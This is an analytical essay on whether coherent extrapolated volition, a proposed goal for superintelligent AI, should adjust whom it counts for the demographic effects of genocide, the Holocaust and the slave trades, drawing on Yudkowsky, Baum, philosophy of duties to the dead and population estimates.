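# Whether coherent extrapolated volition should correct for historical injustice in the population it counts

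## What coherent extrapolated volition is and where its input population comes in

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is one proposal for what people should have a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that it carry out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wishes agree. The AI would start from the people alive when it is switched on. Killing, conquest and forced assimilation helped determine who those people are and what they care about.

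Suppose a people once made up a tenth of humanity, conquerors killed most of them, and their descendants now make up a hundredth. If every living person counts once, the descendants get a hundredth of the influence. Should the procedure keep that share or correct for the killing? Writers on CEV have hardly discussed this question. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) raises it most directly, but only in a few paragraphs of a longer catalogue of ways to manipulate an AI that takes its values from society.

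### One person's volition

Yudkowsky builds the idea from the example of one man, Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was. A helper who gave him box A would be following his request without helping him get what he wants.

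Extrapolation is the step from what Fred says to what Fred would want, and it can cover a short or long distance. At short distance, Fred would agree with the result as soon as somebody explained it. At medium distance, he would need a long education before it looked obvious, and at long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Two other measures describe how well the extrapolation works. "Spread" is unpredictability in the result. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Yudkowsky calls all of these measures ad hoc, but they matter later, since a muddled wish carries less force against other people's wishes than a clear one.

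### From one person to humankind

In 2004, Yudkowsky defined coherent extrapolated volition, in terms he admits are poetic, as what we would wish for if we "knew more", "thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". "Knew more" covers the case of Fred and the diamond. "Thought faster" covers the plan Fred would have preferred after another week of thinking, and Yudkowsky stipulates that it also includes thinking smarter.

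Yudkowsky illustrates the clause about the people we wished we were with Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting others. Fred's real motive is hatred, and he has made up the claim about Steve. But he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would deepen over the years. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Under "grown up farther together", the procedure should model Fred developing among other people rather than in isolation, because real people change one another, sometimes for the better.

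The remaining clauses cover how the AI should combine the extrapolated wishes of billions of people. It should leave options open where humanity's course still depends on decisions that nobody has made, and it may act where wishes cohere. Coherence grows as more people agree and as they care more strongly, and it shrinks as more people clearly disagree. This differs from a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Blocking something takes less agreement than steering everyone towards one particular future.

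Yudkowsky gives a more everyday example in a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop people from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings.

Strength of feeling can make up for small numbers, which could help the people who shrank from a tenth of humanity to a hundredth. But numbers still count, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how much stronger a smaller group's feelings must be to make up the difference. If a determined 10 percent can stop something, the text doesn't establish whether an equally determined 1 percent could.

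He also accepts that the extrapolation may find no agreement. "There is nothing which humanity can be said to 'want'" is a possible answer, and the programmers must not force the machine to give a different one. He is optimistic because he thinks hatreds tend to cancel while goodwill adds up. Two peoples who hate each other pull in opposite directions, for example, but Gandhi's wishes and Martin Luther King's reinforce each other. This is a hunch about how people would turn out, and his only evidence for it is these examples.

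### A first procedure that may replace itself

All of this describes what Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic. A "dynamic" is the procedure that takes in knowledge about people's minds and returns a volition. The initial one is the version that the programmers build. Its main task is to find out what humanity would rather have in its place, which might be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, or no AI of this kind at all. Yudkowsky does not intend it as a permanent government, and he borrows the word "renormalization" for the step in which the procedure rewrites its own rules. The programmers therefore only have to get the initial dynamic right enough for it to work out what humanity would prefer.

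Yudkowsky revised his rules of coherence within the 2004 essay, a change that summaries of CEV tend to skip. He noticed that the rules could make the first version too hard to escape, because if every change requires a compromise, so does getting rid of the rule of compromise. He therefore demoted the rules to features of a possible later arrangement, a "Nice Place to Live", and suggested that a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic. This matters to small groups because the balance of 10 percent against 60 percent, which sounds like a protection for minorities, is least certain to apply in the round that could change the rule on who counts.

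The programmers are to base the initial dynamic on "humanity's billions as they exist today". This is the input population, the set of people whose volitions the machine extrapolates and combines. A majority of them could extend membership later, and Yudkowsky mentions chimpanzees as candidates. A majority could also shrink it. He describes a humanity split into blocs of 80 and 20 percent, in which the larger votes to disenfranchise the smaller. He calls this "a real possibility" but declines to build in a rule against it, arguing that programmers who fix the outcome in advance have taken over the world themselves. He does allow an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who looks at the result and says yes or no.

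Yudkowsky also objects to unequal weights. Asked whether a rare group of wiser people might point to a better goal than the crowd, he replies that weighting volitions by wisdom and kindness "smacks of disenfranchisement". He thinks the extrapolated majority could still adopt such a scheme, but the programmers should not. He was not writing about historical wrongs, and the essay does not discuss how killing helped determine who is alive today.

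### Three choices that come before any values

CEV is one of many procedures for deriving a single group decision from many individual views, as elections and markets do. Economists and philosophers study these procedures under the name of social choice. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) noted this connection and wrote that the literature on CEV had barely discussed it; his keyword searches found one brief exception. He argued that anyone designing such a procedure has to settle three matters, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation. The last column of the table below gives alternatives that Baum considered ethically defensible in 2024.

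| Choice | What the designers settle | CEV's answer | Defensible alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Who counts | Every human alive when the machine runs | All moral subjects; only those who meet some standard of morality |
| Measurement | How to find each one's values | Extrapolation through knowledge, reflection and contact with others | Values as people hold them now |
| Aggregation | How to combine the values | Coherence, a balance of number and strength, though perhaps not in the first round | One person, one vote; more say for more advanced individuals |

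A commenter under the Arbital restatement adds three possible rules for who counts and how much: equal weight for all humans who have ever lived, weight according to present influence, and weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter doubts that any of them is the obvious place to settle. Yudkowsky counts only living people, partly for political reasons and partly for simplicity.

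Baum says designers can't avoid choosing a rule by asking society which one it prefers, because that approach is circular. Society has no aggregate view until somebody has decided whose views to include, how to find them and how to combine them, and different decisions produce different aggregate views. Democracies face the same problem when deciding who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Leaving the decision to the AI doesn't solve the problem, since the AI would also need some population to consult. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) reaches the similar conclusion that combining a society's views doesn't free designers from deep moral commitments and only moves those commitments elsewhere, often where they are hidden.

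The circularity argument falls short of refuting CEV. It shows that somebody must pick the first population without that population's authority, but not that a bad pick is permanent. Yudkowsky had already conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers' starting point has a large effect on what follows. He left open whether that effect lasts. Different starting rules might lead to different final rules, each stable by its own standards, or they might all lead to much the same final rules. The example of women's suffrage can support either side, since an electorate of men did eventually admit women.

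History can interfere with the procedure even when its designers choose well. Baum distinguishes manipulating the design, for example by giving standing only to one's allies, from manipulating what the procedure finds when it runs. Under a fixed rule that everyone alive counts, a faction can change who has standing by killing its rivals, or change what the machine measures by forcibly assimilating them. Past conquerors did not have an AI in mind, but their killings and forced assimilation would change the procedure's input in the same ways.

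The headcount effect is the change that past injustice made to how many people in each group are alive to be counted. It enters through standing, because if each living person gets one share, a group reduced by killing gets no shares for the dead or for the children they would have had.

The value effect is the change that past injustice made to what survivors and their descendants value. It enters coherent extrapolated volition when the process measures people's current values, because extrapolation has to start from existing minds, and subjugation or forced assimilation helped form some of them.

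A massacre can shrink a group while its survivors keep their values, and assimilation can change a group's values without shrinking it. A remedy for one effect may therefore do nothing about the other. For example, giving each survivor ten shares would multiply the weight of whatever the survivors now value, including anything their conquerors taught them to value.

### Where the proposal stands now

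Yudkowsky does not propose CEV for the first very capable AI. In 2004 he wrote that he might scrap the idea within a year. The Arbital restatement calls it far too hard for a first attempt, because the machine would act autonomously on an open-ended task, the goal refers back to itself, and even interpreting a phrase like "know more" requires difficult judgements. It recommends starting with a "Task AGI", a general AI confined to some limited job that gets humanity out of immediate danger. CEV would come later, as a goal that rival parties could agree on in advance despite disagreeing about nearly everything else. The restatement keeps existing humans as the input population.

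The proposal does not fully specify how to combine people's volitions. One candidate method is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each viewpoint has limited influence and can use it on the decisions it cares about most. In the original version, each participant has a random chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg objected to this fallback, and Yudkowsky agreed with him in a 2023 note. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. A 1 percent chance of −100 outweighs a 99 percent chance of +1, so the other 99 percent would give up almost anything to avoid the lottery. Under that fallback, a group's bargaining power depends on both its size and how much harm its members would be glad to do, so a small people with no wish to hurt anybody would have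 little.

Recent writers who discuss CEV tend to treat it as an earlier attempt or as something to argue against. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page last edited in April 2026, still explains the idea in its 2004 wording. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses it under the heading of prior attempts and their limitations.

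Kazeev and Phan (2026) engage with CEV most fully, in *Position*, a workshop paper against aligning AI to aggregated preferences. They endorse the move from what people happen to prefer to what they would want on reflection, but object that CEV is "volitional all the way down" because it still judges correctness by what somebody would want. If an idealized humanity approved of a kindly deception, the AI would deceive. Kazeev and Phan would have developers train AI for competence within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, regardless of what anyone would want. Beyond those requirements, they leave legitimate differences of value to pluralism, where a designer who wants to represent a society's values still has to decide whom to count.

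## Counting the living, the dead or everyone who ever lived

Yudkowsky would count everyone alive when the machine starts, which leaves out everyone killed in past massacres. His reasons are mostly political. They concern what rivals would accept before anyone knows the result and have little to do with what anyone deserves.

### A boundary that rivals could accept

On Arbital, he imagines Alice trying to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that the AI should carry out her extrapolated volition and not Bob's. Nobody has computed either volition, so Alice can't point to a result that the others would like. She could win them over only by convincing them that her volition will be closer to theirs than Bob's is. But if they want the AI to follow a volition close to their own, they would do better to have it extrapolate all of them. He calls this the obvious Schelling point, a game theory term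 for an option that people settle on because it stands out to everybody.

He compares this to two physicists whose figures for the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his number into an AI, and neither would be happy with a figure in between. But both could accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence, especially before it has given an answer.

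In 2004, Yudkowsky already wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic, so he asked what advice they could give its programmers without naming themselves. In his example, Dennis thinks he should own the world, but he can't recommend himself under this rule, and nobody else has a reason to recommend him. Yudkowsky then tested his own position by imagining al-Qaeda programmers, cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, advising an atheist American who is building the same machine. They would like him to follow the Qur'an or count only Muslims, but they know he won't do either. Yudkowsky expects them to settle for telling him to count the whole world.

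A rule that gave extra weight to one named people would fail this test, but a general rule such as "count each people as if nobody had massacred it" might pass because it names no one. Yudkowsky doesn't consider such a rule. It would avoid the bias he had in mind, but somebody would still have to list the massacres, and rivals would have good reason to fight over that list.

He does discuss programmers who keep changing the design until they like the answer, and he would call it gerrymandering if they searched through acceptable designs for one that suited them especially well. He allows them perhaps three tries, which he converts into 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). One fallback he suggests after a failed first try is to extrapolate an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse and unusually nice individuals, so he was willing to consult people who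 have never existed, though only as a last resort.

Yudkowsky's own analysis suggests that the case for the boundary is political. On Arbital, he gives two reasons for leaving out other mammals: including them might build in an error, whereas extrapolated humans could add them later if that turned out to be right, and the animals' extrapolated preferences might be horrible. But he points out that the project's contributors could use both reasons to extrapolate only themselves. The difference is that other humans can support the project, let it pass or get angry about it, and other mammals can't. He says much the same about intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, who "aren't here to protest".

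### Leo Szilard and the uncontacted tribe

The dead are a harder case for this boundary than mammals or aliens, and Yudkowsky partly admits it. He concedes that some of them contributed to the human project, such as I. J. Good, the mathematician who foresaw an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. He also thinks that their extrapolated volitions would probably be less alien than those of anyone else outside the boundary. His remaining reason for leaving them out is political, since "the people who are still alive" is a simple circle that includes everyone in the current political process. He says that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if he is left out, and that a supermajority of the extrapolated living can add him if including him would be fair.

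The 2004 essay allowed a simple majority to admit chimpanzees, so this later wording sets a stricter requirement for admitting Szilard than the essay set for them. Yudkowsky may not have meant anything by the change. Szilard is also an easy case because he was famous and still has admirers who might speak up for him, while a villager whose entire people died in the same week has no one to do so.

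Yudkowsky treats powerless living people differently from the dead. He includes very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and cryonics patients (people whose bodies or brains are frozen in the hope of reviving them), though none of them can vote for or against an AI project. He gives four reasons. Ignoring the powerless living seems more like the act of a "jerk" than ignoring the powerless dead. The powerless living will also be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if they were left out, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

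These reasons don't fit well with what he says about Szilard. If Szilard stays out because he can't protest, the tribe should stay out too. The remark about jerks is an intuition he doesn't explain. The point about relatives applies to the dead as well, since the living descendants of a massacred people could take offence at their ancestors' exclusion. "Everyone who ever lived" is about as simple to state as "everyone alive", though far harder to carry out.

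The remaining difference is presence in the future, and it is a real one, since the tribe has to live under whatever the AI does and Szilard doesn't. But the same reason would favour including people not yet born, whom Yudkowsky also leaves out. Nor does he rely strictly on who is alive today, since he includes the frozen patients because they might come back. If a superintelligence could reconstruct some of the dead well enough to extrapolate them, it might also be able to revive them, which would make them more like the frozen patients than he allows.

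This matters little to a designer who only wants a boundary that people will accept, but it matters a good deal where killing is concerned. Most of the dead can't protest simply because everyone dies, but massacre victims can't protest because someone killed them. A boundary that leaves people out because they can't protest therefore rewards killers for killing more people.

### Who else could claim a share

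Somebody might find it just as obvious to count a group other than the living. The commenter who listed rival rules under the Arbital page includes another that gives equal weight to every creature that anyone could plausibly extrapolate. The commenter assigns some of the rules to characters whose circumstances suggest a bias. Carol, who favours present influence, is rich, and Evelyn, who speaks for future generations, has many children. The commenter concedes that such people may lack a moral argument but says they can surely have an argument of some kind.

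The commenter then argues that the hope for peace counts against equal weights. If the purpose is to get people to cooperate, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that he or she has no incentive to defect. Equal weights would take away most of the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator the project depends on. The commenter also imagines someone who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and wants to avoid being a jerk. The dictator could divide all resources equally among the living or leave everything as it is, and people would justifiably object to either.

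One answer is that a superintelligence would make everyone so rich that shares would hardly matter. The commenter accepts this for people who want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about the world beyond their own lives, and those preferences compete because satisfying them takes resources.

This seems right as far as it goes, and it should worry anyone who hopes to defend a historical correction on grounds of peace. A people that conquerors have driven off its land and reduced from a tenth of humanity to a hundredth can't do much to disrupt an AI project. If weight followed the power to disrupt, that people might get less than a hundredth of the weight. Equal weight for the living is already a concession to fairness, which is why it covers tribes that could never threaten anybody. Once fairness helps decide who counts, keeping the peace is no longer a complete answer to someone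 who asks for more fairness.

A later message under the page refers the commenter to newly added sections, but expresses doubt that they will satisfy. One of these sections gives the AI's builders a special role. The AI would first extrapolate everyone. It would then extrapolate only the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, and let them vote yes or no on the first result. If they voted no, it would extrapolate all existing humans again, but discard the parts of their minds that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and a second no would shut the AI down. Although they could not amend a result, their veto would give them more weight than other people, and history has helped determine who has the money and education to contribute.

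### Adding 109 billion people

Other boundary cases are harder to classify than Szilard. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether to count embryos and fetuses, brain-dead people, patients with severe dementia, the dead, future people, animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials, and whether each hemisphere of a "split-brain" patient should get its own weight. He suggests that designers might start with the adults alive at the time and let their extrapolated volitions decide whether to widen the group. He thinks marginal cases such as fetuses are few enough that the exact line may make little difference. He also warns that if a rule acts only on broad agreement within the group, an ungenerous minority could block protection for those outside it.

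The dead far outnumber the living. The usual estimate, from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, is that about 117 billion people have lived, of whom the 8 billion now alive are nearly 7 percent. Kaneda and Haub (2021), the demographers who made the estimate, start the count in 190,000 BCE and expect it to reach about 121 billion by 2050. They call the work part science and part art because there are no demographic data for more than 99 percent of human existence. A *Scientific American* article of the same title calls 117 billion far too small.

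With 8.2 billion people alive, the estimate implies about 109 billion dead, or 13 for every living person. If everyone were weighted equally, the living would hold 7 percent of the total weight. If 200 billion people had ever lived, the living would hold about 4 percent. The uncertainty in the estimate hardly matters, since the dead are an overwhelming majority on any plausible figure.

A great many of the dead died as small children. Nobody recorded how many, but even one in ten, which is almost certainly far too low, would be about 11 billion, more than everyone now alive. Yudkowsky wrote that the idea that a baby should grow into an adult comes from its genes and its parents, and is nowhere in the mind of a six-month-old. This makes it difficult to extrapolate living infants, and harder still to extrapolate dead ones. For a baby who died in a famine 4,000 years ago, the AI would have to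 supply the whole missing upbringing, and whoever chose that upbringing would largely determine the resulting volition.

Most adults among the dead left no trace of their minds either. Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's early questioners, asked whether the procedure would take the volitions of "current and historical humans" as data. Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of a detailed model of each individual mind. The model should approximate what would happen if someone gave you new knowledge, had you think for a year and watched your opinions over fifty years of growing up. He didn't address the word "historical". No brain, diary or name survives from which to build such a model of a farmer who died before writing existed.

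Yudkowsky offers one way round this. The AI would be estimating the volition of a population, so it may not need much detail about any one person, and he thinks that even crude modelling from very little information might predict some aspects correctly. An AI could perhaps estimate what Bronze Age farmers in general would have wanted. But under his 2004 rules of coherence, an unpredictable volition carries less weight, especially when it favours action. The volitions of well-documented people would therefore carry the most weight among the dead, and those people are more often rulers and conquerors than their victims. If the AI filled the gaps by modelling the dead on the living, it would attribute the survivors' values to the victims, so including the victims would add little new.

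In 2004, Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and pointed out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He was warning programmers against overruling a result merely because it shocked them. Counting everyone who ever lived raises the problem in another form, because the dead would outnumber the living by 13 to one. Extrapolation would change the people of 1800 too. If it led everyone to the same conclusions whatever their century, adding the dead would make no difference, but otherwise the opinions they started with would affect the result.

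An example shows how far counting the dead would correct the headcount effect if all of these difficulties could be solved. One people, A, has 100 members in each generation, and another, B, has 900. Then B's soldiers kill 90 of the 100 members of A. Three more generations follow, each with 10 members of A and 900 of B, and only the last generation is alive when the AI starts. Without the killing, A would have made up 10 percent of the population under any of these counts.

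| Who counts | Members of A | Members of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living generation | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| Everyone from the generation of the killing onwards | 130 | 3,600 | 3.5% |
| The same, plus ten earlier generations | 1,130 | 12,600 | 8.2% |

Counting the dead adds the 90 victims, but it also adds their ancestors, who account for most of the correction in the last row. The size of the correction therefore depends on how long a people had existed before its killers arrived, which has nothing to do with how badly they treated it. Two peoples who suffered the same massacre could end up with very different shares because one was older.

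Counting the dead includes the killers as well as their victims. In the example, the generation that did the killing adds 900 members of B, including the soldiers, compared with the 90 dead of A. Extrapolation might reform the soldiers, as it reformed Fred when he wanted to murder Steve. If the first result fails, the filter Yudkowsky proposes on Arbital might remove some of those who weren't reformed. But that filter depends on what an extrapolated mind would do with unchecked power, so a soldier who would now behave well keeps the same share as each person he killed.

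A still falls short of 10 percent in every row. The gap is always the same 270 people, 90 in each of the three later generations. They were never born because their parents or grandparents died, so counting everyone who ever lived doesn't include them.

### What the dead can claim

Whether or not it is practical, the proposal would have some moral force if the dead had claims of justice. Philosophers who write about reparations have argued for some time about whether they do. Michael Ridge gave a paper called "Giving the Dead Their Due" at Bowling Green State University's 2002 conference on repairing injustice, *The Moral Legacy of Slavery*.

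In *Duties to the Dead*, Stemplowska argues that the living can reduce an injustice after its victims have died. She believes the dead can still be better or worse off, but her argument doesn't rely on this. She starts from the claim that justice has to take some account of what people care about, because each person must decide what is valuable in life and ignoring that decision would be disrespectful. Much of what people care about lies beyond their own deaths. Chopin's wish to have his heart buried in Warsaw, for example, could only come true after he died. Stemplowska also imagines writing a novel and having a thief steal the manuscript from her publisher without her knowledge. Returning it would remove a barrier to her becoming a published novelist, whether or not she was still alive.

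Stemplowska calls such wishes "surviving preferences", a term she takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. In her view, we have no duty of justice to advance a racist project, however much somebody wanted it. She is also willing to grant that the wish must be authentic and not too irrational. A wish is inauthentic if it is merely a product of injustice or if the person wished not to have it.

By contrast, the philosopher Max Horkheimer remarked that "the slain are truly slain," which Stemplowska quotes in order to dispute. On this view, only people who still exist can have claims, so after a massacre the living can neither repay the victims nor wrong them again. Kershnar (2004) takes a related position on slavery, arguing that an injustice can't justify claims to compensation today if its victims and perpetrators are all long dead.

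Much of the dispute is about whether a wish can matter when the person who had it will never know what became of it. Stemplowska's novelist doesn't know about the theft even while she is alive, but most people would say that the thief has still set back her project. Someone who thinks that only experience counts can deny this, but they will also have trouble with CEV, because it takes account of what people want for parts of the world they will never see. A defender of CEV therefore can't easily dismiss the wishes of the dead on the ground that the dead won't experience the outcome.

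Ronald Dworkin's objection is harder for CEV to avoid. He held that a government should make people equal in their personal circumstances but has no duty to fulfill their differing visions of an ideal world equally. Stemplowska disagrees, and she adds that some surviving preferences are personal anyway. But a share in CEV is largely a say in how the world should go, and Dworkin denied that people have a claim to equality in that. The living, unlike the dead, can reply that they have to live in that world.

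Even if Stemplowska is right, her argument doesn't justify giving 109 billion dead people a vote. The duties she defends arise from injustice, so they are owed to victims, not to the dead in general. They are also duties to advance particular wishes, weighed against other demands of justice. If a murdered woman wanted her language to survive, living people could teach it, perhaps with the AI's help, without anyone reconstructing her mind and giving it an equal say over humanity's future. That would do more to honour her wishes than a one-in-117-billion share of the vote, which her killers would also receive.

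Her unborn grandchildren, by contrast, never formed any wishes, so they have no preferences to honour. A defender of correction needs some other reason to count people whom a massacre prevented from being born.

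## How past killing changed who is alive to be counted

Baum's argument depends mostly on people who were never born, and its main case is the genocide of Indigenous peoples.

### Baum's argument

Baum notes that Indigenous peoples once had whole regions to themselves, including the Americas, where they are now a small minority. According to Baum, without the genocide they would make up a much larger part of humanity, perhaps with a large majority in the Americas and a smaller diaspora from ordinary migration. He adds that they tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other peoples do, a claim that needs its own evidence. If this all holds, an AI that combines the values of the living will give less weight to nonhumans and future generations than it would have if the genocide had never happened. Baum concludes that unless designers account for this, their procedure "effectively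 embraces a principle of 'might makes right'", because military victory then brings extra influence over the AI's ethics.

He compares this with algorithmic bias, which he defines as an algorithm's outputs favouring some individuals or groups over others without justification. A program that learns from a racist bank's loan records can reject black applicants even if its programmers have no prejudice. Similarly, engineers who count everyone alive equally can underrepresent Indigenous values without having anything against Indigenous people.

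The weak point in the comparison is the phrase "without a justified reason". A defender of equal counting does have a reason, which is that every living person, Indigenous or not, gets one equal share. The shortfall appears only when a whole group's total is compared with what it would have been without the killing. In discussing good and bad manipulation, Baum writes that if a rule gives standing to all living adults, killing people is neutral by that rule's standard, because the dead no longer have standing. The objection has to come from the law or from an ethical theory outside the procedure. So the charge of bias relies on a standard that the headcount can't supply, and Baum accepts this when he says that designers need a separate standard for manipulation.

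"Might makes right" also needs some qualification. When killers shrink one group, every other group's share of the population rises in proportion, including the shares of peoples who never heard of the war. In 1492, China had about 100 million inhabitants and Spain fewer than 10 million, so most of the influence that Indigenous Americans lost went to bystanders. The conquerors gained more later, as settlers' descendants populated the land. Counting the living doesn't imply that the killing was right, but it leaves one result of the killing uncorrected, which is enough to support Baum's complaint.

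Baum admits that the counterfactual population (the number who would be alive had the genocide not happened) is hard to calculate, because infections from Africa and Eurasia might have emptied much of the Americas even if European migrants had meant no harm. He still thinks it clear that this number would be significantly larger than the actual one. That is enough for his argument, but correcting the count would also require knowing how much larger.

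### The Americas after 1492

Nobody took a census of the Americas before the epidemics arrived. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, therefore collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, without judging their quality. They combined each region's estimates with those for every other region and counted how often each total came up. Their best estimate for 1492 is 60.5 million people, and the middle half of the totals runs from 44.8 to 78.2 million. Older reviews gave about 40 million, and the anthropologist Henry Dobyns gave 112 million. The estimates differ this much because there is so little evidence. For the island of Hispaniola, scholars starting from the same friar's report have estimated anywhere from 60,000 to 8 million people.

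By 1600, about 6 million people remained, a loss of 90 percent.

Turning these figures into a share of today's population takes some assumptions. If 420 million people lived outside the Americas in 1492, which is close to the usual estimates, Indigenous Americans made up 60.5 million of 480.5 million people, or 12.6 percent of humanity. If they had kept that share and the world still had 8.2 billion people, there would now be about 1.03 billion Indigenous Americans, roughly as many as the people of all origins who now live in the Americas. The actual number is around 60 million, although censuses differ on whether to go by language, ancestry or what people call themselves. That is 0.7 percent of humanity, about a seventeenth of the counterfactual figure.

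The table shows how much this answer depends on the assumptions. All of the shares are out of 8.2 billion.

| Assumption | Indigenous Americans today | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Actual population, as a round figure | 60 million | 0.7% |
| 1492 share kept, starting from 60.5 million | 1.03 billion | 12.6% |
| The same, starting from 44.8 million | 790 million | 9.6% |
| The same, starting from 78.2 million | 1.29 billion | 15.7% |
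| 60.5 million, growing 0.1 percentage points a year slower than the world | 605 million | 7.4% |
| 60.5 million, growing 0.1 percentage points a year faster | 1.76 billion | 21.5% |
| Half of the deaths by 1600 undone | 333 million | 4.1% |
| A tenth of the deaths by 1600 undone | 115 million | 1.4% |

The last two rows deal with disease. Koch and colleagues treat epidemics as the main cause of the collapse, alongside war, slavery and famine, but they don't divide the deaths among them. They note that at least eight major diseases arrived and that a new disease commonly killed about 30 percent of a population with no previous exposure. Eight successive losses of that size would leave 5 or 6 percent of the people alive, so disease alone could account for nearly the whole decline.

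This undermines the figure of 1.03 billion as a measure of injustice. The figure assumes that the epidemics never happened, but peaceful traders would have brought smallpox too. If violence, enslavement and the hunger they caused, rather than disease, accounted for a tenth of the 54.5 million deaths, then without those deaths about 11.5 million people would have been alive in 1600 instead of 6 million. The survivors' population has since grown about tenfold, and the same growth would give 115 million people today. This estimate may be too high, because some of those whom the conquerors killed would have died in the next epidemic. But the tenfold growth took place under colonial rule and dispossession, and a free people might have grown faster.

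It's also hard to say which deaths were due to disease alone. Koch and colleagues describe an "environmental hypothesis" on which conquest made the epidemics deadlier. Colonists forced people to move and enslaved them, the sick had nobody to nurse them, and crops failed because too few healthy people were left to work the fields. Birth rates fell as well. If smallpox would have killed three people in ten in a free village but killed five in ten in a labour camp, the conquest caused the two extra deaths, even though all five people died of smallpox. Nobody knows how many such deaths there were across the two continents.

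Baum's claim about the direction of the correction still holds, since even the smallest correction in the table nearly doubles the present Indigenous population. Its size depends mostly on how many of the epidemic deaths the colonists were to blame for, which is partly a moral question that better population figures wouldn't settle.

### The Holocaust

The Holocaust's long-term effect on the Jewish population is hard to estimate, even though it happened within living memory and the records are far better. About 16.5 million Jews were alive in 1939 and 11 million in 1945. The demographer Sergio DellaPergola (2016), in *Entre ciencia y ficción*, estimates that between 5.6 and 5.9 million Jews were killed, and gives three widely differing projections of how many there would have been in 2020 without the Holocaust. The last column compares these projections with a world population of 7.8 billion.

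| Projection for 2020 | Jewish population | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| With the Holocaust | 14.7 million | 1.9 |
| C: add 6 million to the actual figures | 20.7 million | 2.7 |
| B: births peak at 2.7 per woman and fall to 1.3 | 25.9 million | 3.3 |
| A: births peak at 3.5 per woman and fall to 1.7 | 35.1 million | 4.5 |

Projection C adds back the victims but none of the children they would have had. DellaPergola considers it very improbable and includes it only as a lower limit. Children were heavily overrepresented among the dead, and many of the destroyed communities in eastern Europe were young, so the murders also removed a large part of the next generation's parents. The survivors married less and had few children during the persecution, which left an older population that grew slowly for decades. By 2020, the actual population was 11.2 million below projection B and 20.4 million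 below projection A.

These projections can also be used to test the method behind the figure of 1.03 billion for the Americas. Jews made up 7.5 in every 1,000 people in 1939. If they had kept that share, there would have been 58.5 million of them in 2020, two-thirds more than in DellaPergola's highest projection. The rest of the world grew so fast after the war that the Jewish share would have fallen a long way even without the Holocaust. A designer who restored the 1939 share would be correcting for falling death rates in Asia and Africa, which wronged nobody, as well as for the Holocaust. If the method is this inaccurate after 80 years, it deserves little trust after 500, although for the Americas its estimate could be either too high or too low.

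### The slave trades

Slave traders took captives out of Africa for centuries, and the historian Patrick Manning has spent decades studying how this affected the population left behind, including in *African Population Projections, 1850–1960*. The effect depended heavily on the captives' age and sex. Traders exported mostly young adults, who would have had children, so a region could shrink even if it lost only a small fraction of its people each year. Using a simulation that accounted for this, Manning found that slave exports reduced the population of West and Central Africa between 1730 and 1850 and that of East Africa between 1820 and 1880.

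The size of the loss depends on how many people lived there beforehand. Manning (2018), in *African Population and Migration*, says that only fragmentary data exist for the years before 1900, though much of it consists of good estimates of how many captives left. He therefore starts from the much better figures for 1950 and works backwards decade by decade, using growth rates from India where African records are inadequate. He estimates a population of 140 to 150 million in 1850, compared with about 100 million in earlier work. Frankema (2019) places Manning's figures at the top of the range of estimates but notes that they are the only ones based on simulations.

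An older, higher estimate of the loss is still cited. *Understanding the Long-Run Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (Naked Capitalism, 2017), relying on Manning's work from 1990, says that Africa's population in 1800 was half what it would have been without the slave trades. This estimate is hard to apply to Manning's later, revised population figures. If Africa had many more people than he once assumed, the same number of captives was a smaller proportion of them, and the proportional loss was presumably smaller too.

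Manning thinks Africa may have held as much as a seventh of humanity in 1700. After 1950, death rates fell and its population rose from 220 million to about 820 million in 2000. It is now about 1.5 billion, or more than a sixth of humanity. A rule that restored every continent's 1700 share would therefore reduce Africa's influence, even though the rule was meant to correct for the slave trade. Without the slave trade, Africa might have even more people today, but nobody can say whether a larger population in 1850 would have grown as quickly afterwards.

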